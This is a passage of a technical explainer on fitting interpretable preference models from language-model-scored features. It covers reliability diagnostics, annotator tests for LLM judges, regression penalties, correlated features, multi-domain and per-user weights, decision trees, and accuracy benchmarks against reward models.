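The fit produces a score for every letter on every feature, even features that the scorer judged inconsistently or rarely mentioned. Arnaudo and colleagues use two diagnostics to filter out those features.

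The condition number, κ, measures how evenly the comparisons determine the scores. The letters can be drawn as points in a network, with a line between any two that the scorer compared and a thicker line where the comparison reveals more about the feature. If only thin lines connect one group of letters to the rest, the scores may be precise relative to each other within the group, but the group's position relative to the rest is very uncertain. κ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes this network, divided by the second smallest. The smallest is always zero because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. A weaker connection makes the second-smallest eigenvalue smaller and κ larger.

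The reliability coefficient, ρ, is the share of the spread in the scores that reflects real differences between letters. If V is the variance of the estimated scores and ν the average variance due to estimation error, then

ρ = (V − ν) / V

For example, ρ is 0.75 when V = 2 and ν = 0.5. The researchers kept only features with κ of at most 10 and ρ of at least 0.75, which left 21 of the 32, and then refitted the model.

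| Feature | Mentioned in | κ | ρ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experience | 61% | 3.6 | 0.94 | yes |
| Employer prestige | 7% | 8.3 | 0.82 | yes |
| Narrative framing and tone | 16% | 4.9 | 0.72 | no |
| Side-project ambition | 19% | 10.5 | 0.87 | no |
| Maintenance orientation | 5% | 198.5 | 0.86 | no |

Employer prestige passed the filter although the scorer seldom mentioned it, because the scorer's few verdicts on it were consistent with one another. The scorer mentioned narrative framing twice as often, but that feature failed on ρ. The researchers regard it as boilerplate that the scorer mentions whichever letters it is given. Side-project ambition just missed the limit for κ, although the letters did differ in how ambitious the side projects were, so the filter can also remove a genuine feature.

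On the whole, the filter removed the right features. When a language model rated the letters several times on all 32 features, 14 features mainly tracked one of the properties the researchers had planted. After the filter removed 11 features, 14 such features remained. The cut-offs affect the outcome, however. In the essay experiment, stricter cut-offs reduced the number of reliable features from nine to six for three of the four judges.

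Both diagnostics measure only consistency, so a "warmth" score that really counts exclamation marks could pass them. People have to compare the scores with the texts to catch that.

### Checking the scorer against people

Calderon and colleagues made such a comparison for their verdicts. Six students each labelled the same 40 preference pairs on ten features for each pair, giving 400 labels per person. For each feature, they marked one answer as fitting the definition better, both as fitting equally, or the feature as irrelevant.

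The students didn't agree much with each other. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scorer's agreement with their majority label was 0.33. To decide whether that was good enough, the researchers used a procedure from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), which is designed to establish whether a language model can replace human annotators.

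The test sets aside one student annotator at a time and compares that student's labels and the language model's labels with those of the other students. The model gets a point on each item where its label matches at least as many of the others' labels as the student's label does. Suppose the student chose "first answer" and the model chose "equal", while two of the other five students chose "first answer", two chose "equal" and one chose "second answer". Both labels match two others, so the model gets the point. The advantage probability is the share of items on which the model gets a point, averaged over the students. It was 0.85 for this scorer.

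The 85% includes draws, which count in the scorer's favour. The test therefore also calculates the reverse probability, in which draws count for the person. The model wins against an annotator if its probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The scorer passed at 0.1, the strictest of these.

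The result supports using the scorer in place of another student like these six. It doesn't establish that the labels are correct, because the test only compares them with the other annotators' labels. A model that always gave the majority label would have an advantage probability of 1, even if the majority were wrong. If both the students and the scorer mistake a confident tone for expertise, the test can't detect the error.

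A model that passes the test on a mixture of features may still fail on some of them. In one of the datasets used to develop the test, people and language models described images of skin lesions. All the models that could process images passed on colour features, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The 400 labels per student are too few to check each of the 624 features. They also come from only 40 pairs, so one misunderstood answer could affect ten labels.

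A newer version of the test suits preference data better because it doesn't require the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by up to 10%. If human agreement were 0.27, disagreement would be 0.73, so agreement could fall by 0.073, to about 0.20.

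In simulations with known correct labels, the new test made more correct decisions than the old one. On 20 real datasets, language models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people's labels may have too little in common for a model to reproduce. The six students' agreement was not far above this level, though it was calculated with a slightly different measure.

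### What scoring errors do to the weights

A scorer can be as good as a typical annotator and still make many mistakes, which distort the weights. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair gives concrete steps, and it is the first answer half the time, so the entry in the difference vector is 1 or −1. The true weight is 0.8, so people choose the answer with the steps σ(0.8) = 69% of the time.

Now let the scorer get the sign wrong in a random 15% of pairs. Among the pairs it marks as 1, the first answer really has the steps in 85% and lacks them in 15%. People therefore choose the first answer in

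0.85 × 0.69 + 0.15 × 0.31 = 63.3%

of these pairs. The weight that corresponds to 63.3% is log(0.633 / 0.367), or about 0.55. A regression would report this figure instead of 0.8, and more preference pairs wouldn't help, because the new pairs would contain the same share of errors.

Scoring each pair several times can help. If the scorer gave three independent verdicts and a program took the majority, the error rate would fall to 6% and the fitted weight would rise to 0.69. But a language model that misreads an answer once may well misread it again. When Arnaudo and colleagues averaged repeated ratings of the cover letters on the 21 reliable features, the average correlation between each planted property and the feature that tracked it best rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The features' correlation with properties they weren't supposed to measure also rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.103. Averaging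 removes random noise, but not a scorer's tendency to let one property influence the score for another. The two-stage model had a lower correlation with unintended properties, 0.090, and cost about half as much.

An error that sets a score to 0 does less harm than one that reverses its sign. If the 15% of verdicts that are wrong became zeros, people would still choose the answer with the steps in 69% of the remaining pairs, and a regression on this feature alone would recover the weight of 0.8. This is a reason to record a 0 when the verdict changes after the answers are swapped, though swapping only catches errors that depend on the order of the answers.

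If the model has a second feature, the fit can wrongly give it some of the weight that the first feature lost. Suppose a program also records, without error, which answer has a numbered list. People care only about the steps, but in 80% of pairs the answer with the steps also has the list, and in the other 20% the list is in the other answer. If the scorer made no mistakes, the fit would give the steps a weight of 0.8 and the list a weight of 0. With the 15% error rate, it gives the steps 0.43 and the list 0.30.

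The list gets this weight because it helps show when the scorer is wrong. The scorer is wrong in 41% of pairs where it credits one answer with the steps but the other has the list, compared with 4% of pairs where the two measurements agree. If the answer with the steps also had the list in 90% of pairs, the list would get the larger weight, 0.47 against 0.30.

Accuracy on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the numbered list does improve the predictions. But someone reading the weights would conclude that people like numbered lists, and a developer who acted on this might train an assistant to number its paragraphs without giving any steps.

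## How are the weights fitted, and what does a weight mean?

Once the scorer has produced a difference vector for every preference pair, a program runs a regression to find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This step does not use the language models.

### The logistic loss

Write x for the difference vector of a pair, and let y be 1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the first answer a probability of σ(w·x). The second answer gets the rest, 1 − σ(w·x), which equals σ(−w·x). One expression therefore covers both cases:

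P(recorded choice) = σ(y(w·x))

If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest loss:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

The weights are fitted by minimizing the logistic loss, summed over all pairs. Engineers minimize the same loss when they train an opaque reward model, but here they adjust only a few dozen or a few hundred weights. The loss has a single lowest point as long as no feature duplicates the others, so any correct fitting program finds the same weights.

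At that lowest point, the total number of wins the model predicts for answers with a given feature matches the total in the data. Suppose exactly one answer in each of 100 pairs gives concrete steps, and people choose that answer 69 times. The model then also predicts 69 wins in total for the answers with steps, whatever other features it contains.

The formula has no constant term, because a constant would favour the first answer regardless of its content. If the answers are swapped, a prediction of 62% should simply become 38%. Calderon and colleagues also add a mirror image of every pair, with x and y reversed. They do this after separating the training pairs from the test pairs, so a pair and its mirror image are never split between the two sets. A model of an AI judge may need a constant to allow for position bias. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems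 for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes one in a model of how a language model chooses between ways of running an emergency department.

### Putting features on one scale

Most fits add a penalty on large weights, which only makes sense if the sizes of the weights are comparable. Suppose 100 extra words lower an answer's score by 0.3. If the feature counts words, its weight is −0.003, and if it counts hundreds of words, its weight is −0.3. The predictions are identical, but a penalty proportional to the weight's absolute value is a hundred times as large in the second version.

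The usual remedy is standardisation, which means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Go and colleagues do this to every feature before subtracting one answer's scores from the other's. The averages cancel in that subtraction, but they matter when the model scores a single answer, because the average answer in the training data now scores zero.

A standardised weight describes the effect of one standard deviation, not of one point on the scorer's scale, and the choice of unit can change which feature looks most important. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, Go and colleagues' model gives helpfulness a weight of 0.246 and sufficient detail a weight of 0.235. The example scores in their paper move in steps of 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.49 for detail, presumably because these are the sizes, in standard deviations, of one point on the ten-point scale. If so, detail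 has the larger weight per point, about 0.12 compared with 0.09 for helpfulness.

Verdicts of −1, 0 and 1 are already on the same scale, but standardising them still affects rare features. If "warns about damage" is non-zero in only 2% of pairs, its standard deviation is about 0.14, so standardising turns a verdict of 1 into about 7. The feature then needs only a seventh of the weight to have the same effect, which makes the penalty much less likely to remove it.

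### How a penalty removes a weak feature

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the example with concrete steps, sources and length has 300 preference pairs. In 100 of them the answers differ only in whether they give steps, in another 100 only in whether they cite sources, and in the last 100 only in length. People choose the answer with steps 69 times, the answer with sources 62 times and the longer answer 43 times. Because the answers in each pair differ in only one feature, each weight can be calculated separately. Without a penalty, the weights are log(69/31) = 0.80, log(62/38) = 0.49 and log(43/57) = −0.28, close to the 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 of the original example.

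With data like these, an L1 penalty has the same effect as moving λ wins to the losing side. For λ = 8, the weight on steps becomes log(61/39) = 0.45. The weight on length becomes exactly zero, because the longer answers were only seven wins short of an even split, which is fewer than λ.

| Feature | Wins in 100 | No penalty | L1, λ = 5 | L1, λ = 8 | L1, λ = 12 | L2, λ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
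| concrete steps | 69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| cites sources | 62 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.28 |
| long | 43 | −0.28 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

The L2 penalty in the last column shrinks the weight on steps as much as the L1 penalty with λ = 8 does, but it does not reduce the weight on length to zero. An L2 penalty's pull toward zero is λ times the weight, so it weakens as the weight shrinks, while an L1 penalty's pull stays at λ however small the weight becomes.

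The L1 penalty removed length even though the example started from a true weight of −0.3. The evidence for keeping it was thin, because a split at least as uneven as 43 to 57 would occur about one time in five even if people didn't care about length at all. A weight of zero in a sparse model means that the data contained too little evidence to keep the feature. The penalty also makes the remaining weights too small. It gives steps a weight of 0.45, whereas fitting to the choices alone would give 0.80.

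Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the training pairs into five parts, fit the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. They average the five results for each candidate value of λ, then fit the model on all the training pairs using the best value. Go and colleagues also used this procedure to choose between L1 and L2.

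Cross-validation selects λ for predictive accuracy, regardless of how many features the model keeps. If two values of λ give almost equally accurate predictions and one keeps ten features instead of forty, a person who wants to read the model may prefer the ten-feature version even if it is slightly less accurate.

### What a weight means

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x. A weight is therefore the change in the log-odds when its feature goes up by one unit and all the other features stay the same. A weight of 0.8 multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability, so the same weight raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 69% but a 90% chance only to 95%.

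Calderon and colleagues still convert weights into average percentage changes. On their data, one more unit of a feature raises the probability of being chosen by roughly 50 times the feature's weight, in relative percent. A weight of 0.08 therefore means a relative increase of about 4%, for example from 50% to 52%. The factor is 50 because the mirrored pairs make the average prediction exactly one half. The approximation works for small weights, and theirs were all below 0.25.

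A weight applies only when all other features stay the same. Adding concrete steps to an answer usually makes it longer too. In the example, the steps add 0.8 and the extra length subtracts 0.3, so the net change is 0.5. A regression on recorded choices can't by itself show whether the edit would cause people to choose differently.

Weights also depend on how consistently people choose. If half of the people in the example had clicked at random, the weight on steps would fall from 0.8 to 0.38 and the weight on sources from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the people who did read the answers cared about both features as much as before. The ratio between the two weights barely changes, so ratios are safer for comparing groups than the weights themselves. In the emergency department study, each option has two outcomes, and the ratio of their fitted weights gives the trade-off between them.

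### When features overlap

We can hold one feature fixed while another changes only if the data contain pairs in which they differ. Calderon and colleagues' list includes both "helpfulness" and "usefulness". If a scorer gave them identical scores on every answer, only the sum of their weights would affect the predictions. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would fit as well as 0.8 and 0, or 5 and −4.2. An L2 penalty would produce the equal split, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights. An L1 penalty would rule out 5 and −4.2 but would be the same for 0.4 and 0.4 as for 0.8 and 0, so the result would depend on details of the software.

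Real features overlap without being identical, and then a few pairs can decide how the weight is divided. Suppose the more helpful answer is also the more useful one in 190 of 200 pairs, and people choose it 69% of the time. These pairs fix the sum of the two weights at 0.8. The other ten pairs, in which the features favour different answers, fix the difference between them:

| Wins for the more helpful answer in the ten pairs | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on usefulness |
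|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.82 | −0.02 |

Even if people care about both equally, chance alone produces a split of at least 7 to 3 in either direction about a third of the time. Two samples from the same people could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what they value. The two models make the same prediction for 95% of the pairs, so comparing their accuracy would hardly reveal the disagreement.

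Overlap between features can also reverse the sign of a weight. In an example from *Concept Gradient* (2022), which proposes a method for explaining neural networks, the outcome is y = a + b, one feature measures a, and the other measures a + 0.1b. Both features rise with the outcome, but the only weighted sum that reproduces y exactly is −9 times the first plus 10 times the second. A reader of the weights would conclude that the first feature lowers the outcome.

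The compositional preference models of 2023 show how much this can matter in practice. Go and colleagues fitted the same 14 features to the same helpfulness judgments with two different scorers, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. These are some of the resulting weights:

| Feature | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
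| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| easy-to-understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The last feature is named after a fault, but a high score means the fault is absent. The scorer was instructed to give 1 to an answer that fails to consider the context and 10 to one that takes it into account, so the large positive weight means that people liked answers that fit their situation. "Biased", "repetitive" and "too-long" are scored the same way.

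The most important feature is helpfulness with GPT-3.5 and attention to context with Flan-T5-XL. Go and colleagues describe the order of the features as generally consistent apart from a few exceptions. The rank correlation between the two full lists is only 0.27, but it rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and context. The description is fair if those three count as the exceptions, though they are large exceptions because they include the top feature on each list.

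The features were mostly positively correlated, so some of this is probably due to how the fit split weight between correlated features. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, "readability" gets −0.120 and "easy-to-understand" gets 0.124. Raising an answer's score on both features by the same amount therefore barely changes its overall score, and the negative weight doesn't show that people like text that is hard to read. The two scorers may also have understood the features differently. The weights alone aren't enough to separate these explanations, and the paper reports them without margins of error.

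One remedy is to fit a separate model for each feature. In *Concept Gradient*, explaining one concept at a time agreed better with attributes that people had labelled. Separate models avoid reversed signs, but they give each of several similar features full credit for the same effect, and their weights can't be added up to make a prediction. Another remedy is to reduce the overlap between features before fitting. Arnaudo and colleagues report that their features predict about as well as established alternatives while being fewer and less redundant. When similar features remain, it helps to report the sum of their weights, which the data determine much better than the individual values. Refitting the model on random resamples of the pairs shows which weights are stable enough to interpret alone. None of these methods helps when an influence on preferences has no feature of its own, because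 its effect can end up in the weights of features correlated with it.

### One set of weights for several domains

The same feature can matter more for one kind of request than for another. With 400 pairs left in each domain, Calderon and colleagues had too few to estimate hundreds of weights separately. Pooling all eight domains gives more data but assumes that people want the same things from a recipe as from legal advice. Their hierarchical multi-domain regression is a compromise. The weights for domain d are

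β(d) = b + s(d)

where b is shared by all domains and s(d) is the domain's own deviation. The 75 shared features can have both parts. A feature that belongs to particular domains has only the deviation.

A program chooses b and all the deviations together, by minimizing

Σ_d Σ_i [ℓ(y, β(d)·x) + α ℓ(y, b·x)] + λ_b‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s(d)‖₁

Here ℓ is the logistic loss of one pair, i runs over the pairs in a domain, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term measures how well the full weights of each domain predict its choices. The second measures how well the shared weights alone predict them. The researchers set α to 1/8, one over the number of domains. The last two terms are L1 penalties on the shared weights and on the deviations.

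The penalties lead to short descriptions. Suppose the weight on concrete steps should be 0.8 for food, travel and software but 0.2 for legal advice. If shared weights and deviations are penalized equally, the total penalty is smallest with a shared weight of 0.8 and a single deviation of −0.6 for legal advice. That penalty is 1.4λ, compared with 2.6λ for four separate weights, and a reader has to read two numbers instead of four.

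Removing software from this example shows why the extra loss is there. The weights are then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and any shared weight between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same penalty, 1.4 times λ. The first term of the formula doesn't distinguish between these values, because it depends only on the sum of b and s(d). The choice matters only for a new domain, which has no deviation, so the model must rely on b alone. The extra loss picks the shared weight that predicts best by itself, which is about 0.6 if the three domains are equally large.

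Calderon and colleagues tested the model on twelve preference mechanisms: human choices, nine AI judges and two opaque reward models. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent. To measure accuracy on unseen domains, they fitted the regression on seven domains and tested it on the eighth.

| Model | Verdicts, known domains | Verdicts, unseen domains | Ratings, known domains | Ratings, unseen domains |
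|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Without the extra loss | 78.3 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Shared weights only | 77.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Separate weights per domain | 77.9 | – | 76.6 | – |

With verdicts as scores, the extra loss adds 1.3 percentage points on unseen domains and almost nothing on known ones, which fits its purpose. With ratings, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points. A regression with only shared weights does nearly as well on unseen domains in both formats, so the extra loss mostly corrects a weakness that the deviations introduce. The deviations help on known domains, especially for human choices, where the full model reaches 65.5% with verdicts, compared with 62.3% for the shared weights alone.

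The eighth domain was also not entirely new. The regression was fitted without data from this domain, but the proposer had been given other pairs from it, and those pairs helped determine which features counted as shared.

The penalties also affect what a reader would conclude about people's preferences from the fitted weights. When Calderon and colleagues made λ_b sixteen times as large in a fit to human choices, the number of non-zero shared weights fell from 52 to 6, while the average number of non-zero deviations per domain rose from 23 to 29. A reader would conclude from the first fit that what people consider a good answer is largely the same across domains, but from the second that it mostly depends on the domain. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity but found that the features with the largest weights stayed roughly the same. For the explanations they display, they set the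 penalties by hand, choosing λ_s to emphasize the differences between domains.

### Learning one person's weights from a few answers

A single user may answer only a dozen questions, which is too few to estimate ten weights from the answers alone. The fit then also needs an assumption about which weights are plausible, and an L2 penalty provides one. The penalty is equivalent to a prior (a probability distribution held before seeing any data) in which each weight follows a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ. The penalty of 18 in the earlier table corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.24.

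The curve can be centred on values other than zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues add a second penalty, (μ/2)‖w − m‖², that pulls a person's weights towards values m. They calculate m from the person's corrections to statements about what that person's choices seem to show. A larger μ gives these corrections more influence relative to the choices.

Handa and colleagues take the prior from the language model instead. Their system, OPEN, has GPT-4 propose ten features and rank them by importance. All the weights start with an average of zero, since nobody knows whether this user likes or dislikes science, for example. The ranking determines only the spread. Each weight is a draw from a bell curve around zero, multiplied by 1.2 − 0.12i for the feature at position i. If the count starts at 0, the multipliers run from 1.2 down to 0.12. (If it started at 1, the tenth feature would have no spread, and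 no answer could change its weight.) A feature that GPT-4 ranks high can thus end up with a strongly positive or negative weight, while a low-ranked one stays near zero unless the user's answers strongly indicate otherwise.

OPEN represents its uncertainty as a collection of personas, also called particles, each of which is one complete set of weights that the user might have. The next table has a simplified example with four personas and two features. The weights for science are spread more widely because the example assumes that GPT-4 ranked science higher. The system asks whether the user would rather read an article about science or one about politics, and the user picks science.

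| Persona | Weight on science | Weight on politics | Chance of picking science | Share after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.13 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.06 |

For persona 2, the difference between the options is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. Every persona starts with a share of one quarter. After the answer, a program multiplies each share by the probability of that answer under that persona, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The average weight on science rises from 0 to 0.69, and its standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.88. The average weight on politics falls to −0.31, although the user has expressed no view on politics by itself.

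After a few more answers, one persona would hold nearly the whole share. To prevent this, OPEN fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws a new set from it. In the example, the new weights on science would scatter around 0.69. The paper describes the curve only by a mean and a standard deviation. If the program treats each feature separately, the new personas lose any connection between weights, such as that this user likes science more than politics, however much they like each one.

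OPEN also uses these personas to choose questions. It selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty over the possible answers. This equals the uncertainty of the personas' averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions, so a good question is one on which the personas disagree. For science against politics, the four predictions average 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The individual predictions have an average uncertainty of 0.68 bits, so the expected gain is 0.32 bits. If every persona gives science and sport equal weight, the expected gain from comparing those two topics is zero, because each individual prediction is 50% and so is the average.

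In the real system, each option combines two of the ten features, which makes 990 possible questions. A program evaluates them all, considering only the next answer, and picks the best one. GPT-4 then puts that question into words, with an example article for each option.

Handa and colleagues also tested whether the exact weights matter or only their order. OPEN predicted users' choices between real articles less well when they kept its final ranking of the features but discarded the learned weights. A ranking can't show whether the top feature outweighs the next two combined, and many choices depend on that.

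### Trees and products of features

In all these models, the effects of the features add up. Concrete steps contribute 0.8 whether or not the answer is correct, even though clear steps are of little use when the answer is wrong. Calderon and colleagues accept this limitation because people understand a linear model with a few features better than most alternatives.

A decision tree doesn't make this assumption. Min Li fitted trees to 2,000 preference pairs in which people had rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These five features came with the dataset rather than from a language model. The fitting algorithm starts with all the pairs and splits them by the difference between the two answers' ratings on one feature, for example by whether the first answer is at least one point more helpful. It chooses the split that makes the recorded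 choices most probable, then splits each part again. The tree's prediction for a new pair is the share of training pairs in the same final group whose first answer won.

Li limited the trees to three levels to balance accuracy and readability. The tree for human choices split first on helpfulness, then on correctness, then on coherence, and the tree for GPT-4o's choices had almost the same structure. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity.

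Li also built a reward model this way, using a neural network to produce the five ratings. It scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while the opaque model it was based on scored 94.3. But Li had also trained the network's last layer on extra ratings, so the improvement may not come from the tree.

A tree with three levels has at most eight final groups, and anyone can trace a pair through it. But it doesn't give each feature a single number, because the effect of a feature such as correctness depends on which branch the pair is in. A tiny difference can also send a pair down another branch. In the reward model based on Gemma-2-27B, the first split separates differences in predicted helpfulness of about 0.03. A tree that works on differences also gives no score to a single answer, and it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which a weighted sum never does.

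A smaller change to the additive model is to include products of features. Suppose "playful request" is 1 if the request is playful and 0 otherwise, humour has a weight of −0.2, and the product of the two has a weight of 0.6. Humour then counts against an answer to a serious question but has a net weight of 0.4 for a playful one. If both features describe the answer, such as steps and correctness, the product has to be calculated for each answer before subtracting. If the two differences were multiplied instead, swapping the answers would change the sign of both and leave their product the same, so the model would no longer treat the two positions alike. Products of this kind therefore require ratings of each answer, because verdicts record only differences.

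The main drawback is the number of products. The 29 features that Arnaudo and colleagues found in online debates would have 406 pairwise products, and Calderon and colleagues' 624 features would have 194,376. *EviSnap* (2026), a recommender system, limits the number by describing users and items by the same K concepts and multiplying only a user's interest in a concept by the item's score on that concept. With separate terms for the user and the item, it has 3K weights. In a model of one person's choices between two items, the user terms would cancel, leaving 2K. A reader would still have to combine two numbers to see what a concept is worth, and the result would differ between users.

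## How well do these models predict choices?

A fitted model predicts that people will choose whichever answer it gives more than a 50% chance. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it predicts correctly. Guessing gets half of the pairs right, but the upper limit is usually far below 100% because people don't choose consistently. In the running example, where people pick the answer with concrete steps 69% of the time, a model with exactly the right weight would still be wrong in 31% of the pairs. An accuracy between 60% and 70% can therefore mean that the model is poor or that the choices are hard to predict. Comparing it with the accuracy of other methods on the same pairs helps distinguish the two.

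### Votes on forum answers

Calderon and colleagues took five of their eight domains from Reddit and one from StackOverflow, using votes as preference labels. The preferred answer had at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. It was also posted later, so it didn't win by having more time to collect votes, and the two answers were about the same length, so length predicts little. The other two domains are existing datasets, PKU for safety and UltraFeedback for general requests. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so one eighth of the preferences described as human come from a language model.

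The researchers used half of each domain's 800 pairs to propose features. They randomly split the remaining 3,200 pairs 25 times, each time using 2,800 for fitting and 400 for testing. The average accuracy was 66.0% with ratings as feature scores and 65.5% with verdicts. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but all its tables match the figures given here.) With 3,200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so neither format is clearly better.

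The table compares these results, in percent, with those of four opaque models. The judge takes the majority vote of eight Gemini-1.5-Flash prompts, each with ten example choices. The tuned Llama is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on preference pairs from the same eight domains. QRM and Skywork are existing reward models, which the researchers did not modify.

| Domain | Features, verdicts | Features, ratings | Judge | Tuned Llama | QRM | Skywork |
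|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 63.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| Software | 70.8 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 58.5 | 57.4 |
| Legal advice | 62.3 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 72.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Food | 61.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Travel | 66.1 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Books and films | 67.1 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
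| PKU (safety) | 61.0 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 60.1 |
| Mean | 65.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 58.3 |

On average, the model with named features does as well as the best judge and the tuned Llama. Smaller neural networks tuned on the same data reached only 57% to 61%. The figures for single domains are much less certain, because each comes from 400 pairs and has a margin of error of almost 5 points.

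The named features' lead of about eight points over the ready-made reward models comes entirely from the forums, where QRM and Skywork average 54% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. On UltraFeedback and PKU, datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models, the two do about as well as the named features, and Skywork has the best result on UltraFeedback. So the two reward models had probably learned different preferences from those of Reddit voters, and nobody had adjusted them to match those voters.

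A fairer comparison uses the regression's accuracy on a domain left out of the fit, which was 62.9% with verdicts and 63.3% with ratings. Both are still about five points better than the reward models, although the regression had the benefit of training on other forums.

Both reward models also date from 2024, when they were the best of their size on RewardBench, so these results don't show how named features compare with 2026 reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports that its model has better alignment performance than conventional reward models, but that model, like Min Li's decision tree, doesn't use features that a language model proposed.

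The same regression predicts AI judges better than it predicts people. When the scores were verdicts, its accuracy for the nine judges ranged from 78% to 85%. This task is easier because the researchers removed every pair on which a judge's choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers, which excludes the closest decisions, and because the features also come from a language model. The two judges that the regression predicted best were both versions of Gemini-1.5-Pro, the model that had scored the features.

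Still, the regression reproduces more than what language models have in common. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.0% of these pairs, while the closest judge from another developer agreed with GPT-4o on 76.8%.

### How much do the proposed features add?

A language model can also pick the better answer directly, without any features. Gemini-1.5-Pro reached 64.0% this way on the eight domains. Having it score named features and then fitting weights to the scores adds only 1.5 to 2 points and takes far more computing than asking the model a single question. Calderon and colleagues consider the ensemble of eight long prompts more comparable in computing, and it did as well as the feature-based method.

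The gain was larger in a test of persuasion by Arnaudo and colleagues. Their data came from ChangeMyView, the forum where people mark replies that changed their minds. In 2016, Chenhao Tan and colleagues had matched each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, choosing the one closest in topic. A model therefore can't succeed by learning which subjects people change their minds about. Arnaudo and colleagues fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression on 400 of these pairs and tested it once on 800 held-out pairs. They repeated this for several sets of features:

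| Features | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Tan and colleagues | 3,205 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0 |
| Proposed from pairwise comparisons | 29 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0 |
| The reliably measured ones among these | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5 |
| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0 |
| Proposed without data | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6 |
| Proposed from one long prompt | 42 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3 |
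| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8 |
| None, language model picks the winner | – | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9 |

The four feature sets proposed by a language model use ratings here. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text, and nobody has named what each number stands for. The expert features include word overlap between post and reply, measures of style, and counts of individual words, which bring the total into the thousands.

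With 29 features, the regression comes within about one point of the expert set and is 5.7 points better than the scorer's direct choice. The 5.7-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, even if the errors in the regression's and the scorer's figures were independent.

Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. The intervals overlap too much to establish that the 29 discovered features predict better than embeddings, or even better than 16 features that GPT-5.4 listed from a short description of the task. The number of words in a reply alone gives an accuracy 9.3 points above chance, nearly three quarters of the 12.6 points that the discovered features reach. Some of those features may get part of their weight from their correlation with length, since a long reply has more room for examples and careful definitions.

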